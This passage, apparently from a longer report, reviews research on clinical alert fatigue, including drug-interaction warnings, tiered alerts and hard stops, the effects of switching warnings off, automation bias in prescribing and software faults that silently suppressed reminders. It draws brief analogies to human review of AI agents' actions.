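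Clinicians with more patients or more visits accepted reminders about as often as the rest. But each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate, so a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would be expected to accept 14% with one more per visit. Each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats was associated with a further 10% drop. To test whether clinicians respond less to an alert over time, the researchers tracked acceptance of six new reminders from the month they launched. Only acceptance of the flu vaccination reminder started high and then fell, probably because many patients had been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season.

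These results favour uninformative alerts and complicated work as the causes, rather than busyness or habituation, but they fit reminders better than drug warnings. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug warnings, so the rate had almost no room to fall. The effect of repeats was about the same size as for reminders, but it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for other factors. The test of habituation was also narrow. These clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, and someone who had already learned to ignore reminders in general would show no decline when a new type arrived. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which responses to a single alert, about recruiting patients for research, fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

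Other studies support the point about uninformative warnings. Doctors overrode 60% of the genetic warnings about painkillers when the patient had already had such a drug, but only about 4%, by subtraction, when the patient had not. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* also found that clinicians were far less likely to accept an interaction warning about a drug the patient had received before. A doctor may learn something important from a warning when starting a new prescription, but learns little when renewing an old one.

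The same warning can also be useful to one doctor and not to another. Biady, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, showed 20 Australian doctors and pharmacists the warnings that appeared most often at one hospital. An anaesthetist saw several of them almost daily, because the standard drugs for nausea after surgery trigger them, and said "we just click past". General practitioners, who seldom prescribe those drugs, were the most likely to follow the advice. All 20 warnings had the database's highest grade, and one pharmacist said that seeing "Major" on everything made it seem less important.

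On this view, fatigue is partly learned from experience. Doctors respond to warnings about as often as responding has been useful, much as Axelsson expected the security officer to do when 98 of every 100 alarms were false. Rest or a lighter schedule would not change that. Making warnings more accurate or removing the useless ones might, but hospitals that have tried to switch warnings off have found it hard to agree on which ones.

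### A telephone call for every override

Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan made overriding much harder. If a doctor orders two drugs that should not be combined according to their official instructions, the software displays "Contraindication!" and stops the order. To continue, the doctor has to phone a hospital pharmacist for a password, which changes daily, and then enter a reason.

*Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) examined these warnings from December 2011 to November 2012. The log held 1,449, but many were repeats. Some doctors pressed "cancel" to dismiss the warning, found that they had cancelled the order, and started again. After the researchers merged repeats for the same doctor, patient and pair of drugs, 170 warnings remained. Doctors gave up the order in 59 cases and obtained a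 password in 111, an override rate of 65.3%.

That is lower than the rate in Leuven, but the comparison doesn't show that the telephone call made the difference, because the Leuven figure includes repeats, the two hospitals warn about different drugs, and Hokkaido had no comparison group without the password. The call does rule out absent-minded clicks. All 111 overrides came from doctors who knew there was a warning and went to some trouble to get past it, which suggests that much of the overriding elsewhere is deliberate too. The most common override was for a statin with a fibrate, two drugs that lower blood fats.

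The extra effort produced little useful information. The doctors chose "other" as their reason in nearly every case, and Nasuhara and colleagues suspect negligence. The software recorded when a pharmacist issued a password but not the conversation, which was the most valuable part of the procedure.

Nasuhara and colleagues found no injury from a drug interaction in the records of patients whose doctors had overridden a warning. This is reassuring about the doctors' judgement, but there were only 111 overrides. If the true rate of injury were 2.7%, higher than in two of van der Sijs's three studies, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding no injuries in that many overrides. The researchers thought the password was useful for safety but worried that it might be too great a burden and add to the fatigue.

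### The pharmacists behind the warning

Leuven accepts that doctors will override most warnings and has a clinical pharmacist review the overrides of very severe ones afterwards. Every day except Sunday, the pharmacist reads the doctor's reason for each of these overrides and consults the patient's record. If the danger is real, the pharmacist writes a recommendation in the record, and also telephones the doctor if the risk is serious.

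Van De Sijpe and colleagues report that pharmacists reviewed 14,320 overrides over the two years and saw nothing to change in 13,867 of them. They gave advice on the other 453 (3.2%), and doctors accepted 79.2% of it. That makes about 360 prescriptions for which doctors had dismissed a pop-up shortly before but accepted advice from a pharmacist who had looked at the patient.

The anticoagulant warnings show most clearly why the second check was necessary. Doctors usually overrode them with the reason "no concurrent therapy", meaning that the patient was switching drugs and would not take both. Pharmacists reviewed 8,159 of these overrides and saw no need to intervene in 8,071. In the other 88, the patient was in fact on two anticoagulants at once, with a high risk of major bleeding. Van De Sijpe and colleagues take these 88 overrides as a strong sign of alert fatigue. When the pharmacists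 pointed out the overlap, the doctors accepted their advice in all 88 cases.

Someone reading only the reasons could not have told the 88 from the 8,071. Each reason told later readers why the doctor had overridden the warning, but the pharmacists found the errors by checking the dates on the prescriptions. Similarly, when a user approves an AI agent's actions with one click after another, a second reviewer who sees only the approval or the user's one-line explanation is likely to repeat the user's mistake. The reviewer needs to see the command itself and the state of the files it would change.

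Some arithmetic shows how much a second reader can add. Let the first reader catch a share *a* of the harmful items on the display, and the second reader a share *b* of those that the first lets through. Together they catch

a + (1 − a) × b

If an inattentive first reader catches 10% and the second catches half of the rest, the total is 55%. Raising the first reader's rate to 20% brings the total to 60%, while raising the second reader's rate from 50% to 60% brings it to 64%. So when the first reader pays little attention, effort is better spent on improving the second check than on making the pop-up harder to ignore.

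The calculation assumes that the second reader doesn't affect the first, but in practice they may. Van der Sijs names trust in a pharmacy check as a hidden cause of bad overrides, and notes that the check may not exist. In the example, a first reader who stops looking lowers the catch rate by only five points while the second reader is at work, but if the hospital has cut the pharmacist's post, nobody catches anything.

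The second reader can tire as well. Pharmacists in Leuven reviewed about 23 overrides per working day and found something to correct less than once a day. Doctors learned to click past warnings when similarly few of them mattered. The pharmacists had more time for each case and no patient waiting, which may be enough to keep them attentive, but Van De Sijpe and colleagues did not measure how many dangerous overrides they missed. The pharmacists reviewed only 42% of all overrides, partly because the service ignores a warning for 14 days once a pharmacist has reviewed it for that patient.

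A daily review also comes too late to prevent some harm, since a patient may take the first dose before the pharmacist sees the order. The delay is tolerable for a drug whose danger builds up over days. A daily review would do much less good with an agent that deletes a database, because the second check has to happen before the action.

The Leuven pharmacists reviewed only what the software had flagged, a small fraction of more than four million prescriptions. In Erlangen, pharmacists went through each patient's whole list of drugs. Bauer and colleagues counted 86 interventions there that began with a warning and 158 that did not. About half of the 158 were for problems with the choice of drug, such as a patient who needed a medicine that no one had prescribed.

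## Ranking drug warnings and switching some off

Hospitals have two main ways to deal with too many drug warnings. They can use tiered alerting, which keeps every warning on the display but makes some more prominent than others. Or they can switch off a whole class of warnings, making the display less complete in the hope that doctors will pay more attention to the rest.

In the earlier formula, tiering is meant to raise d, the chance of catching a harmful order on the display, without changing s, the share displayed. Switching off a class of warnings lowers s to raise d. Hospitals have measured how often doctors accept the remaining warnings, which is a rough guide to d, but they have seldom measured the effect on s.

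### Three levels of force

The best-known evidence for tiers is *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009), which compared two academic hospitals from February 2004 to February 2005. Both hospitals used the same service to look up interactions, but one displayed the warnings in three tiers and the other displayed them all alike. In the tiered system, a level 1 warning was a hard stop, which prevented the doctor from placing the order. A level 2 warning interrupted the doctor, who had to respond before going on. A level 3 warning appeared on the screen as information and required no response.

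Doctors accepted 29% of 31,876 warnings at the hospital with tiered warnings and 10% of 39,474 at the other. They accepted 100% of the most severe warnings at the first hospital and 34% at the second.

The 100% is partly automatic, because a doctor who can't proceed is counted as accepting the warning whether or not they read it or agreed with it. The 34% is more informative, because it means that doctors who had a choice went ahead with two thirds of the orders that the tiered hospital would have blocked. Some of them may have had good reasons, but acceptance rates don't show how many.

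Hard stops also contributed very little to the overall difference. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Overriding Alerts…Like Surfin' the Web* (2009), a newsletter article on the study, level 1 warnings made up 0.2% of the total, which would be about 64 warnings at the tiered hospital. Doctors there accepted roughly 6,000 more warnings than they would have at the other hospital's rate, and hard stops account for about 40 of those.

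Almost all the rest came from level 2, where doctors could override the warnings. They accepted 29% of these warnings at the tiered hospital and 10% of the equivalent warnings at the other. A conference slide, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, attributes the difference to less alert fatigue, because the tiered hospital interrupted its doctors less often. That is plausible, but the hospitals also had different doctors and patients, and comparing only two hospitals can't separate those differences from the effect of the tiers.

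Accounts of the study disagree about whether the untiered hospital interrupted doctors. Patient Safety Solutions reported that the hospital did not interrupt them at all, in which case the study mostly compared interrupting doctors with not interrupting them. The slide's explanation makes sense only if the untiered hospital interrupted doctors more than the tiered one did.

### A hospital that lost its tiers

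Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had strongly tiered drug warnings and then gave them up, which allows a comparison within one institution. Its outpatient clinics used in-house software with three levels of warning: a hard stop, an interrupting warning and a passive notice. On 31 May 2015 the hospital moved to a commercial system that interrupted doctors for all three levels and distinguished the levels only by colour, icon and label. Interrupting warnings about interactions rose from about 2 per 100 orders to about 11. Doctors' acceptance of the most severe warnings fell from 100% to 8.4%, and of the middle level from 29.3% to 7.5%.

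The new system drew on a much larger database, so some of the fall could reflect less important warnings. To allow for this, the hospital's researchers compared how often doctors accepted warnings about the same pairs of drugs under each system. Doctors accepted 29.6% of the warnings about citalopram, an antidepressant, with omeprazole, which reduces stomach acid, under the old system and 8.9% under the new one. Acceptance of the warning about amlodipine with simvastatin fell from 20.6% to 5.8%.

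The software changed in other ways besides losing the tiers. The old software warned doctors as soon as they selected a drug, while the new software warned them only when they were signing the finished order, when changing it meant redoing work. The new software also let doctors dismiss several warnings with one click. The researchers thought that losing the tiers mattered most, but they relied partly on the earlier comparison between two hospitals, which has its own problems.

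The colours and labels in the new system did not prevent the fall, and an experiment in Rotterdam also suggests that labels are a weak form of tiering. Van der Sijs added each interaction's level of seriousness to the text of the warning. The title of the chapter on this experiment gives the result as "better informed but increased overriding". Doctors may have overridden more warnings because a label such as "low" gave them a reason to. The tiers at the Brigham had also changed what doctors had to do next.

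A hospital that wants tiers also needs a ranking, and experts don't agree on one. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* reports that its expert panel considered tiering one of the most important ways to reduce overriding, but did not agree on how many levels there should be or what to call them. Ranking is difficult partly because the companies that grade interactions don't know the patient. One panellist also argued that the same risk should count as more severe when an easy alternative exists. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, which compares three commercial databases, also calls for a common way to grade severity. When researchers checked five hospital systems for warnings about 15 high-priority types of interaction, both American systems covered all of them, the British and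 Korean systems about 11, and the Belgian one about 9.

### Switching off the middle grade

Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, a 400-bed teaching hospital in Baltimore, switched some warnings off instead. Its software had interrupted doctors for drug interactions graded intermediate or severe. A safety committee found that doctors rarely accepted these warnings and that other hospitals showed far fewer, so on 22 January 2014 the hospital stopped displaying the intermediate ones. The committee expected this to remove about three quarters of the interaction warnings, and hoped that doctors would then accept more of the severe ones and more warnings about allergies and duplicate orders.

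*The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after. The share of orders that triggered at least one warning fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. Doctors cancelled 5.3% of these orders before the change and 7.4% after it. They placed almost the same number of orders in both periods, so the percentages imply that the number of cancellations fell from about 3,280 to 2,910.

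A single order could trigger as many as 21 warnings, and most types appeared together in one window, in the same font and colour. When a doctor pressed "Erase Order" after several warnings, the researchers could not tell which one had been decisive, so they looked separately at orders that had triggered only one.

| Subject of the single warning | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 398 of 19,217 (2.1%) | 175 of 4,461 (3.9%) |
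| Duplicate order | 1,429 of 18,544 (7.7%) | 1,799 of 23,290 (7.7%) |
| Allergy | 486 of 2,274 (21.4%) | 394 of 2,199 (17.9%) |
| Earlier side effect | 23 of 104 (22.1%) | 56 of 208 (26.9%) |

Acceptance of interaction warnings nearly doubled, from 2.1% to 3.9%, but the first figure averages intermediate and severe warnings, while the second covers only severe ones.

Suppose doctors had always accepted 3.9% of severe warnings, and the first period also contained 4,461 of them. Those would account for 175 of the 398 acceptances. The other 223 would have come from 14,756 intermediate warnings, an acceptance rate of 1.5%. On these assumptions, removing the intermediate warnings would raise the average acceptance rate from 2.1% to 3.9% without any doctor behaving differently. The researchers could not distinguish the two grades in the earlier records, and acknowledged that comparing severe warnings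 alone might have shown no change.

The warnings that the hospital left alone are a better test of whether doctors had attention to spare. Acceptance of duplicate warnings did not change, and acceptance of allergy warnings fell. Acceptance rose for warnings about earlier side effects, but there were so few of them that the rise could easily be chance. The fall for allergies may also be due to how warnings were counted, because an allergy warning that used to share a window with an intermediate interaction now counted as a single warning. Even so, nothing in the table suggests that doctors gave the attention freed from interaction warnings to other dangers.

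The change may not have relieved doctors much, since they still saw a warning on about one order in six. The software also warned about a duplicate whenever they reordered a drug given in the past 24 hours, even one they commonly reorder several times a day. After the change, these duplicate warnings made up 77% of single warnings.

The study did not measure harm to patients. Doctors cancelled 223 fewer orders in response to a single interaction warning than before. Some of those cancellations might have spared patients a dangerous combination, and others might have denied them a useful drug. The records also don't show whether a doctor who cancelled an order entered it again later.

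The Brigham later made a similar change and measured its effect better. In March 2016 it hid the lowest of its three warning levels, which halved the number of interaction warnings that interrupted doctors. Acceptance of the most severe warnings rose from 9.1% to 12.7%, and of the middle level from 6.9% to 9.2%. Because these rates were calculated separately for each level, they can't have risen just because the mildest warnings were no longer counted. The increases suggest that doctors respond somewhat better when they see fewer warnings, though they still overrode 87% of the most severe ones.

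Professional advice now favours switching some warnings off. The American Medical Informatics Association's *Best Practices for Reducing Unnecessary Medication Alerts* (2025) recommends limiting interaction warnings to severe risks, much as Bayview did. It also recommends suppressing warnings about drugs in the same order set, a ready-made group of orders for a particular situation. The second rule is more clearly justified, provided that whoever compiled the set considered the combination.

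### Why 24 clinicians could not agree on what to remove

A hospital could ask its staff which individual warnings they can do without, instead of removing a whole grade. *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2008) describes how the Erasmus hospital in Rotterdam did this. The researchers took the 24 interaction warnings that doctors there overrode most often, which made up 72% of all overridden interaction warnings in October 2005. They showed a printed screenshot of each to six hospital pharmacists and to six specialists or trainees from each of internal medicine, cardiology and surgery. Each person said whether the hospital could safely switch the warning off everywhere, and why.

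Only 145 of the 576 answers (25%) favoured switching a warning off, and there was no warning that everyone wanted to switch off. The researchers had expected a good deal of agreement because many doctors had complained about the number of warnings. The warning about taking certain beta-blockers with insulin got the most votes for switching off, 13 out of 24. Six of the 18 doctors would not switch off any warnings.

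The pharmacists, who don't receive the warnings while prescribing, were the most willing to remove them, voting to do so in 44% of their answers, compared with 3% for the surgeons. The surgeons said that they and their trainees knew too little about drug interactions to do without the warnings.

Much of the disagreement came from differences in how departments work. The Dutch national database gives its highest seriousness grade to the warning about combining potassium supplements with diuretics that make the body retain potassium, yet 11 people would have removed it. Internists and cardiologists prescribe this combination on purpose when a patient's potassium is low, and they measure potassium routinely. Surgeons admitted that they don't measure it regularly and wanted to keep the warning. Hiding the warning adds little risk in internal medicine, where a laboratory test already checks for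 the danger, but in surgery the warning may be the only check.

Other combinations are safe when one specialist prescribes both drugs but not when two specialists prescribe one each. For example, a urologist may prescribe an alpha-blocker for an enlarged prostate to a patient who already takes a beta-blocker prescribed by an internist. Both drugs can lower blood pressure, and the internist may know little about the urologist's drug. If a hospital removed the warning because specialists know their own drugs, it would lose the warning in the cases where it is most useful.

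Some of the reasons for removing a warning were weak. Clinicians often said they already knew about an interaction, but people make mistakes with things they know. Van der Sijs cites a British study in which 57% of prescribing errors happened when a doctor had the right plan but carried it out wrongly, for instance because of an interruption. Trainees asked to remove warnings more often than specialists did, and more often gave as their reason that they never acted on them. Votes to remove a warning were unrelated to how serious the database rated it, but rose with the number of times doctors had overridden it. A committee that follows its users' wishes may therefore remove the most familiar warnings, regardless of how serious they are.

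Van der Sijs and colleagues concluded that switching warnings off across the whole hospital was not feasible. The software had no other way to switch them off, so they suggested that future systems hide a warning only for particular specialties, or only while the patient has a normal test result. The internists unanimously wanted to remove four of the warnings for their own specialty, which would have reduced the number of warnings they overrode by 19%.

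Some warnings could also go to a different person. Calcium tablets, for example, stop the body from absorbing certain antibiotics unless the patient takes them some hours apart, and nurses give the doses. Van der Sijs taught doctors and nurses on eight wards about such pairs and gave them a table of the required intervals. The share of these pairs that patients received too close together fell from 56% to 36%, and was 39% two years later. Doctors still prescribed the wrong times in 87% of cases, but nurses with the table on the wall corrected many of them. When van der Sijs proposed making nurses formally responsible for correcting the times, the head nurses and the doctors in charge refused.

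### Half the warnings, half the patients at risk

A sensible-looking rule for removing warnings can fail to separate dangerous cases from harmless ones. In May 2007, after many complaints, the Dutch national database stopped warning about some combinations of drugs that lengthen the QT interval. It kept the warning mainly for drugs with a known risk of causing torsades de pointes, a dangerous heart rhythm. Experts based the new list on published literature, and nobody had tested it on patients.

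Van der Sijs tested the new rules on 49 patients whose doctors had overridden the old warning in 2006 and who had electrocardiograms from before and after. In 15 of them, the QT interval had become long enough, or had lengthened enough, to put them at increased risk. The new rules would have produced 23 warnings for the 49 patients, covering 7 of the 15 at risk.

So the new rules would have kept 47% of the warnings and covered 47% of the patients at risk. A hospital could expect the same result from discarding half of its warnings at random. The share of warnings that concerned a patient at risk barely changed, from 31% to 30%, so doctors would have had no more reason to trust the remaining warnings. The rules used only the names of the drugs, but the risk also depends on the patient's age, sex, heart disease, kidney function and potassium level.

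The group was small, and it included only patients with two electrocardiograms, who had more risk factors than the rest. A long QT interval is also only a sign of danger. But any hospital could apply the method before it switches off a warning, by running the new rule on old cases and counting how many of the patients at risk the rule would have missed.

### A block that delayed treatment

*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) summarises a trial in which two Philadelphia hospitals tested a hard stop for one pair of drugs, warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and patients who take both drugs are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists already phoned doctors who prescribed the two together, but some doctors kept doing it.

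From August 2006, Strom's team randomly assigned nearly 2,000 trainee doctors and nurse practitioners to two groups. In one, the software refused the order with a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. A doctor could get around this by phoning the pharmacy, or by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. The other group continued to get the pharmacists' calls.

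Strom's team defined the desired response as the doctor not reordering the drug within ten minutes. Doctors responded this way after 57% of 194 blocked orders, compared with 13.5% of 148 similar orders in the other group. The ten-minute limit probably makes the block look more effective than it was, because a pharmacist might take longer than that to reach a doctor by phone. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined, though the two groups still differed at the end.

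The hospitals' ethics board had been so sure the block would work that it questioned whether it was ethical to withhold it from half of the doctors. Six months later the board stopped the trial early because the block had delayed necessary treatment for four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, said that none of the four came to harm.

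The block affected only 52 patients and delayed treatment for four of them, or about one in 13. The trial did not establish how many patients the block saved from bleeding, and Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harm.

A doctor can dismiss a false alarm with one click if it is an ordinary pop-up, but a false alarm that blocks the order can leave a patient without treatment for days. These blocks, or hard stops, therefore suit combinations that almost nobody should receive, such as those behind the 0.2% of warnings in the top tier of Paterno's study. They are a poor fit for warfarin and this antibiotic, because some patients need both. A block on such a pair needs a quick override and someone to check every day whether any blocked patient is still waiting for a drug.

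### Testing the software with invented orders

The Leapfrog Group, an American organisation founded by large employers, tests whether hospital software across the country warns about the right things, which the studies of single hospitals don't show. Hospital staff enter orders, some of them dangerous, for invented patients and record whether the software warns them.

Patient Safety Solutions reports that in 2009 hospitals caught 92.9% of orders for drugs to which the patient was allergic, and in 2018 they caught 98.4%. For orders that need more advanced checks, such as whether a drug suits the patient's age, the figure rose from 29.6% to 46.1%. The software therefore still gave no warning for more than half of these orders in 2018, and adjusting the warning tiers cannot fix that.

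The results depended heavily on how each hospital had set up its software. According to Healthcare IT News' *EHRs still posing big safety risks in many hospitals*, the second most popular product had some of the lowest scores, but at least one hospital using each of the nine products had a perfect score.

The test also contains nuisance orders, which are harmless and should not raise a warning. These show whether hospitals improve their scores by warning about everything. Among 1,599 hospitals that took the test in both 2017 and 2018, the average score rose from 58.1% to 66.2%. The share of potentially fatal orders that drew a warning rose from 78.8% to 83.0%, so about one in six still drew none. Hospitals handled 89.0% of nuisance orders correctly in 2017 and 89.7% in 2018, so they made almost no progress on unnecessary warnings.

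Hospitals that warned about at least one nuisance order scored about three percentage points higher overall. The researchers who analysed the results suspected that some hospitals were raising their scores by issuing too many warnings. The difference is small, though, and a hospital can score well while avoiding nuisance warnings, since most nuisance orders passed without a warning.

The test continues, and the Leapfrog Group's instructions now include a section distinguishing hard stops from warnings that only interrupt. But the score reflects what the software displays to the person entering the invented orders, so a hospital could score very well with warnings that its own doctors override nine times out of ten.

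## What happens when a warning is missing

In the Leapfrog Group's 2018 test, about one potentially fatal order in six drew no warning. A doctor who enters such an order for a real patient sees the same screen as after a safe one. The doctor may still spot the danger, as doctors had to before the software existed. But a doctor who usually gets warnings about dangerous orders may take the lack of one to mean that the software has checked the order and determined that it is safe.

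A doctor who sees no warning can often reasonably infer that an order is safe. Suppose one order in 100 is dangerous and the software flags nine in ten dangerous orders. About one unflagged order in 1,000 is then dangerous, so the doctor has less reason to study unflagged orders. If the software breaks and flags nothing, one unflagged order in 100 is dangerous, but, as with Axelsson's intrusion alarms, the doctor would hardly notice the difference.

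### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer suggested in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) that trust in a warning system has two dimensions. Compliance is how readily people act when a warning appears, and reliance is how much they refrain from acting or looking for trouble when there is none. Doctors who override nine in ten warnings show low compliance, but they may still rely heavily on the software when it gives no warning.

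Reliance is hard to observe because it consists of not doing something. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues measured it in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (2005) by tracking the eyes of 39 student pilots. Each pilot flew a simulated drone, searched the ground for targets and watched a set of gauges for system failures. One group had no help with the gauges. The other three groups heard an alert when a gauge showed a failure, and the researchers told them whether to expect errors from the alert and what kind. There were ten failures in all.

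| Alert | Share of time looking at the gauges | Delay before looking, when busy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 19 seconds after the failure |
| Always right | 5.7% | 4.5 seconds after the alert |
| Mainly false alarms (three, with one miss) | 11.3% | 16 seconds after the alert |
| Mainly misses (three, with one false alarm) | 18.6% | 4.0 seconds after the alert |

Pilots with a perfect alert looked at the gauges less than half as much as pilots without one, which left more time for the search. Pilots who expected the alert to miss some failures responded to alerts just as fast, but watched the gauges more than pilots without an alert. Despite the extra watching, they detected 58% of the failures that came while they were inspecting a target, compared with 92% for pilots without an alert. These percentages are rough, because each group had about ten pilots and there were few failures.

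Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, used far more failures. Thirty-two students steered a cursor with a joystick while reading an awkward gauge in 80 half-minute trials, 40 of which contained a failure. In one group, the alert missed 32 of those failures. When it did sound, these students responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as the group with a perfect alert (0.41 seconds), so the misses had not reduced their compliance.

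Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms harm performance more than misses do. In another group the alert sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure, and those students took 1.69 seconds to respond to a real failure. They also steered badly while the alert was silent, apparently because they kept checking a gauge they could safely have ignored.

Wickens and Colcombe reached the opposite conclusion in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*. Their student pilots watched for aircraft on a collision course, and an alert that gave four false alarms for every miss helped them more than one that made both errors equally often. Both results may be right. The alert in the collision study sounded for 16 of 34 harmless aircraft, a much lower rate than 32 in 40, and most designers would probably accept some false alarms to avoid a missed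 collision.

The students in Dixon's study show that people can keep checking for problems when no warning appears. They caught 95% of the failures that the alert missed. But they knew that the alert missed failures, it missed four in five, and after every trial the screen flashed green or red to show whether they had been right. A doctor who gets no warning when prescribing a dangerous drug gets no such feedback either, and may never learn that the software should have warned them.

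### Nine prescriptions and an instruction to double-check

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested how people prescribe when they expect warnings and one fails to appear. The participants were 120 students in the last two years of Australian medical degrees, who would soon be prescribing as junior doctors.

Each student worked through nine invented patients in a simulated prescribing system. Each patient came with a brief history and a list of three or eight medicines to prescribe. One medicine on each list was clearly wrong for that patient and too dangerous to prescribe, and the others were safe. A pharmacist rated one of the nine planted errors potentially lethal and five serious. The students could identify the error using a standard drug reference, which they could open from the same screens.

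The software behaved in three different ways, each for three of the student's scenarios:

- It warned about the planted error and nothing else.
- It failed to warn about the planted error and gave a false warning about a safe medicine.
- It gave no warnings, and the students knew that it was not checking.

Lyell and colleagues randomly paired patients with behaviours. They told the students that the warnings were "highly accurate, but occasionally have been incorrect", and that they should always double-check with the drug reference.

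| Software | Missed the planted error | Left out a safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct warnings | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Faulty warnings | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct warnings prevented most of the errors students would otherwise have made. But when the software failed to flag an error, students missed it far more often than when they had no software. Neither a longer list nor an interruption in the middle of the task significantly changed this effect.

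These results put a number on h in the earlier formula, the chance of catching a harmful item that the filter doesn't show. It was 51% when students knew that they were on their own and 22% when they thought the software was checking. They caught 92% of the errors it flagged. If the software flags a share s of errors, students find

0.92 × s + 0.22 × (1 − s)

which is more than 0.51 only if s is above about 0.41. Software that flagged fewer than two errors in five would therefore leave these students worse off than no software. Some real systems have been in that region. For orders that need more advanced checks, hospitals in the Leapfrog test were below that level in 2009 and only just above it in 2018. The threshold for practising doctors could be lower, because they know more about drugs than students do, or higher, because they override most of the warnings they see.

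The experiment does not isolate the effect of a missing warning, because every scenario with a missing warning also contained a false one. Students who dealt with the false warning may have thought they had found the patient's problem and stopped looking. Separating the two effects would require a fourth condition, in which the software gives no warning but the student believes it is working. The students also knew that no real patient could come to harm, and few had any training in electronic prescribing.

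### What the students looked up

The simulated system recorded each time a student opened the drug reference. Lyell's team analysed these records in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), leaving out the scenarios with an interruption. They measured whether students opened the entry for the dangerous medicine and what share of their time on each scenario they spent reading the reference.

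When students used the reference, they spent 34% of their time on it if they had no warnings, 26.6% if the warnings were faulty and 18.2% if they were correct. The warnings also changed which entries they read. Without warnings, students opened the entry for the dangerous medicine in 47% of scenarios. When faulty warnings missed that medicine and flagged a safe one, they opened the dangerous medicine's entry in only 15% of scenarios and the safe one's about half the time, roughly three times as often.

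Fewer look-ups explain only part of the increase in missed errors. Among students who opened the right entry, 35% still missed the error without warnings and 46% missed it with faulty warnings. Among those who did not open it, the figures were 58% and 83%. The overall miss rate rose from 47% to 77%, but it would have risen only to about 54% if the students had looked things up less often and otherwise stayed as alert as before.

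So most of the increase seems to have come from students thinking less about the prescription, whether or not they opened the reference. This split is rough, because students who look things up may differ in other ways from those who don't. But the conclusion fits another analysis of the same experiment, in which students who missed errors had a lower mental load than those who caught them.

This is discouraging for designers who hope to solve the problem by making people click through to the evidence. A developer who has to open an agent's log before approving its work may still miss the error. Lyell and colleagues report that training people about automation bias and prompting them to verify have had little success so far.

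### A heart drug with a new code

Hospitals sometimes switch warnings off on purpose, but software faults can also remove them by accident. Wright, Hickman and colleagues investigated four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, two of which stopped a reminder from appearing (*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, 2016).

The first concerned amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats that commonly makes the thyroid gland underactive. The software reminded doctors to order a thyroid test for any patient who had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. In November 2009, the record system's code for the drug changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the reminder, which kept searching for 40.

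Patients already on amiodarone kept the old code, so their reminders continued. New patients had the new code, but none were due for a reminder for a year, so the fault had no visible effect in the first year. After that, the number of reminders fell slowly as some patients came off the drug and others started it.

In February 2013 Adam Wright, who led the study, was demonstrating the software and happened to pick this reminder as his example. It failed to appear for several test patients who had been on amiodarone for more than a year without a thyroid test. Staff corrected the rule the next day, more than three years after the code changed. Wright and colleagues estimated from the normal trend that the reminder should have appeared 33,293 times during the fault. It appeared 23,519 times, 9,774 fewer than expected. The number of patients affected was probably smaller, because one patient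 can set off the same reminder repeatedly.

The discovery prompted the team to plot the daily count for each of the 201 active reminders. One plot showed that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead, which Massachusetts law requires, had dwindled in 2009, stopped, and abruptly resumed in 2011, while the reminders for children of one, three and four had continued as usual. Someone had added conditions for the patient's sex and smoking status to the rule without specifying which values to match. The software treated the empty conditions as false for every child, so the reminder never appeared. Wright's team suspected that an employee had meant to edit a different rule.

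Reconstructing this history was difficult. Staff were supposed to note every rule change in a separate database, but it had no entry for this rule since 2006. A software fault had garbled the sequence and dates in the automatic change log, so the team finally compared old backup tapes. Somebody had later removed the two conditions, also without a note, so the hospital had broken and repaired the rule without anyone recording that it had failed.

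The other two faults produced too many reminders. After a software upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy filled with suggestions for mammograms, cervical smears and cholesterol tests. In the other case, a separate service that classifies drugs stopped classifying any drug as part of the group that includes aspirin, so doctors got reminders to prescribe a drug from that group to heart patients who were already taking one.

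| Fault | Estimated error in the number of reminders | Duration | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed code for amiodarone | 9,774 too few | Over three years | A chance demonstration |
| Empty conditions in the lead rule | 176,708 too few | 850 days | A plot of daily counts, after the repair |
| Software upgrade | 859,182 too many | A few days | Users complained at once |
| Faulty drug classification | 69,592 too many | 19 days | Users complained almost at once |

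Four faults at one hospital are not enough to establish how long faults of each kind usually last. Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers at American hospitals, and 27 had experienced at least one fault. User reports were the most common way of finding faults, named by 24 respondents, while only six named reviews of how the warnings were performing. The respondents were volunteers from a mailing list, and they could count only the faults that somebody had found. If hospitals depend mainly on users to find faults, their figures will understate how often warnings go missing.

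In *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018) found similar causes beyond the Brigham, including changed codes and trouble during upgrades, across organisations and record systems.

### When an exception is too broad

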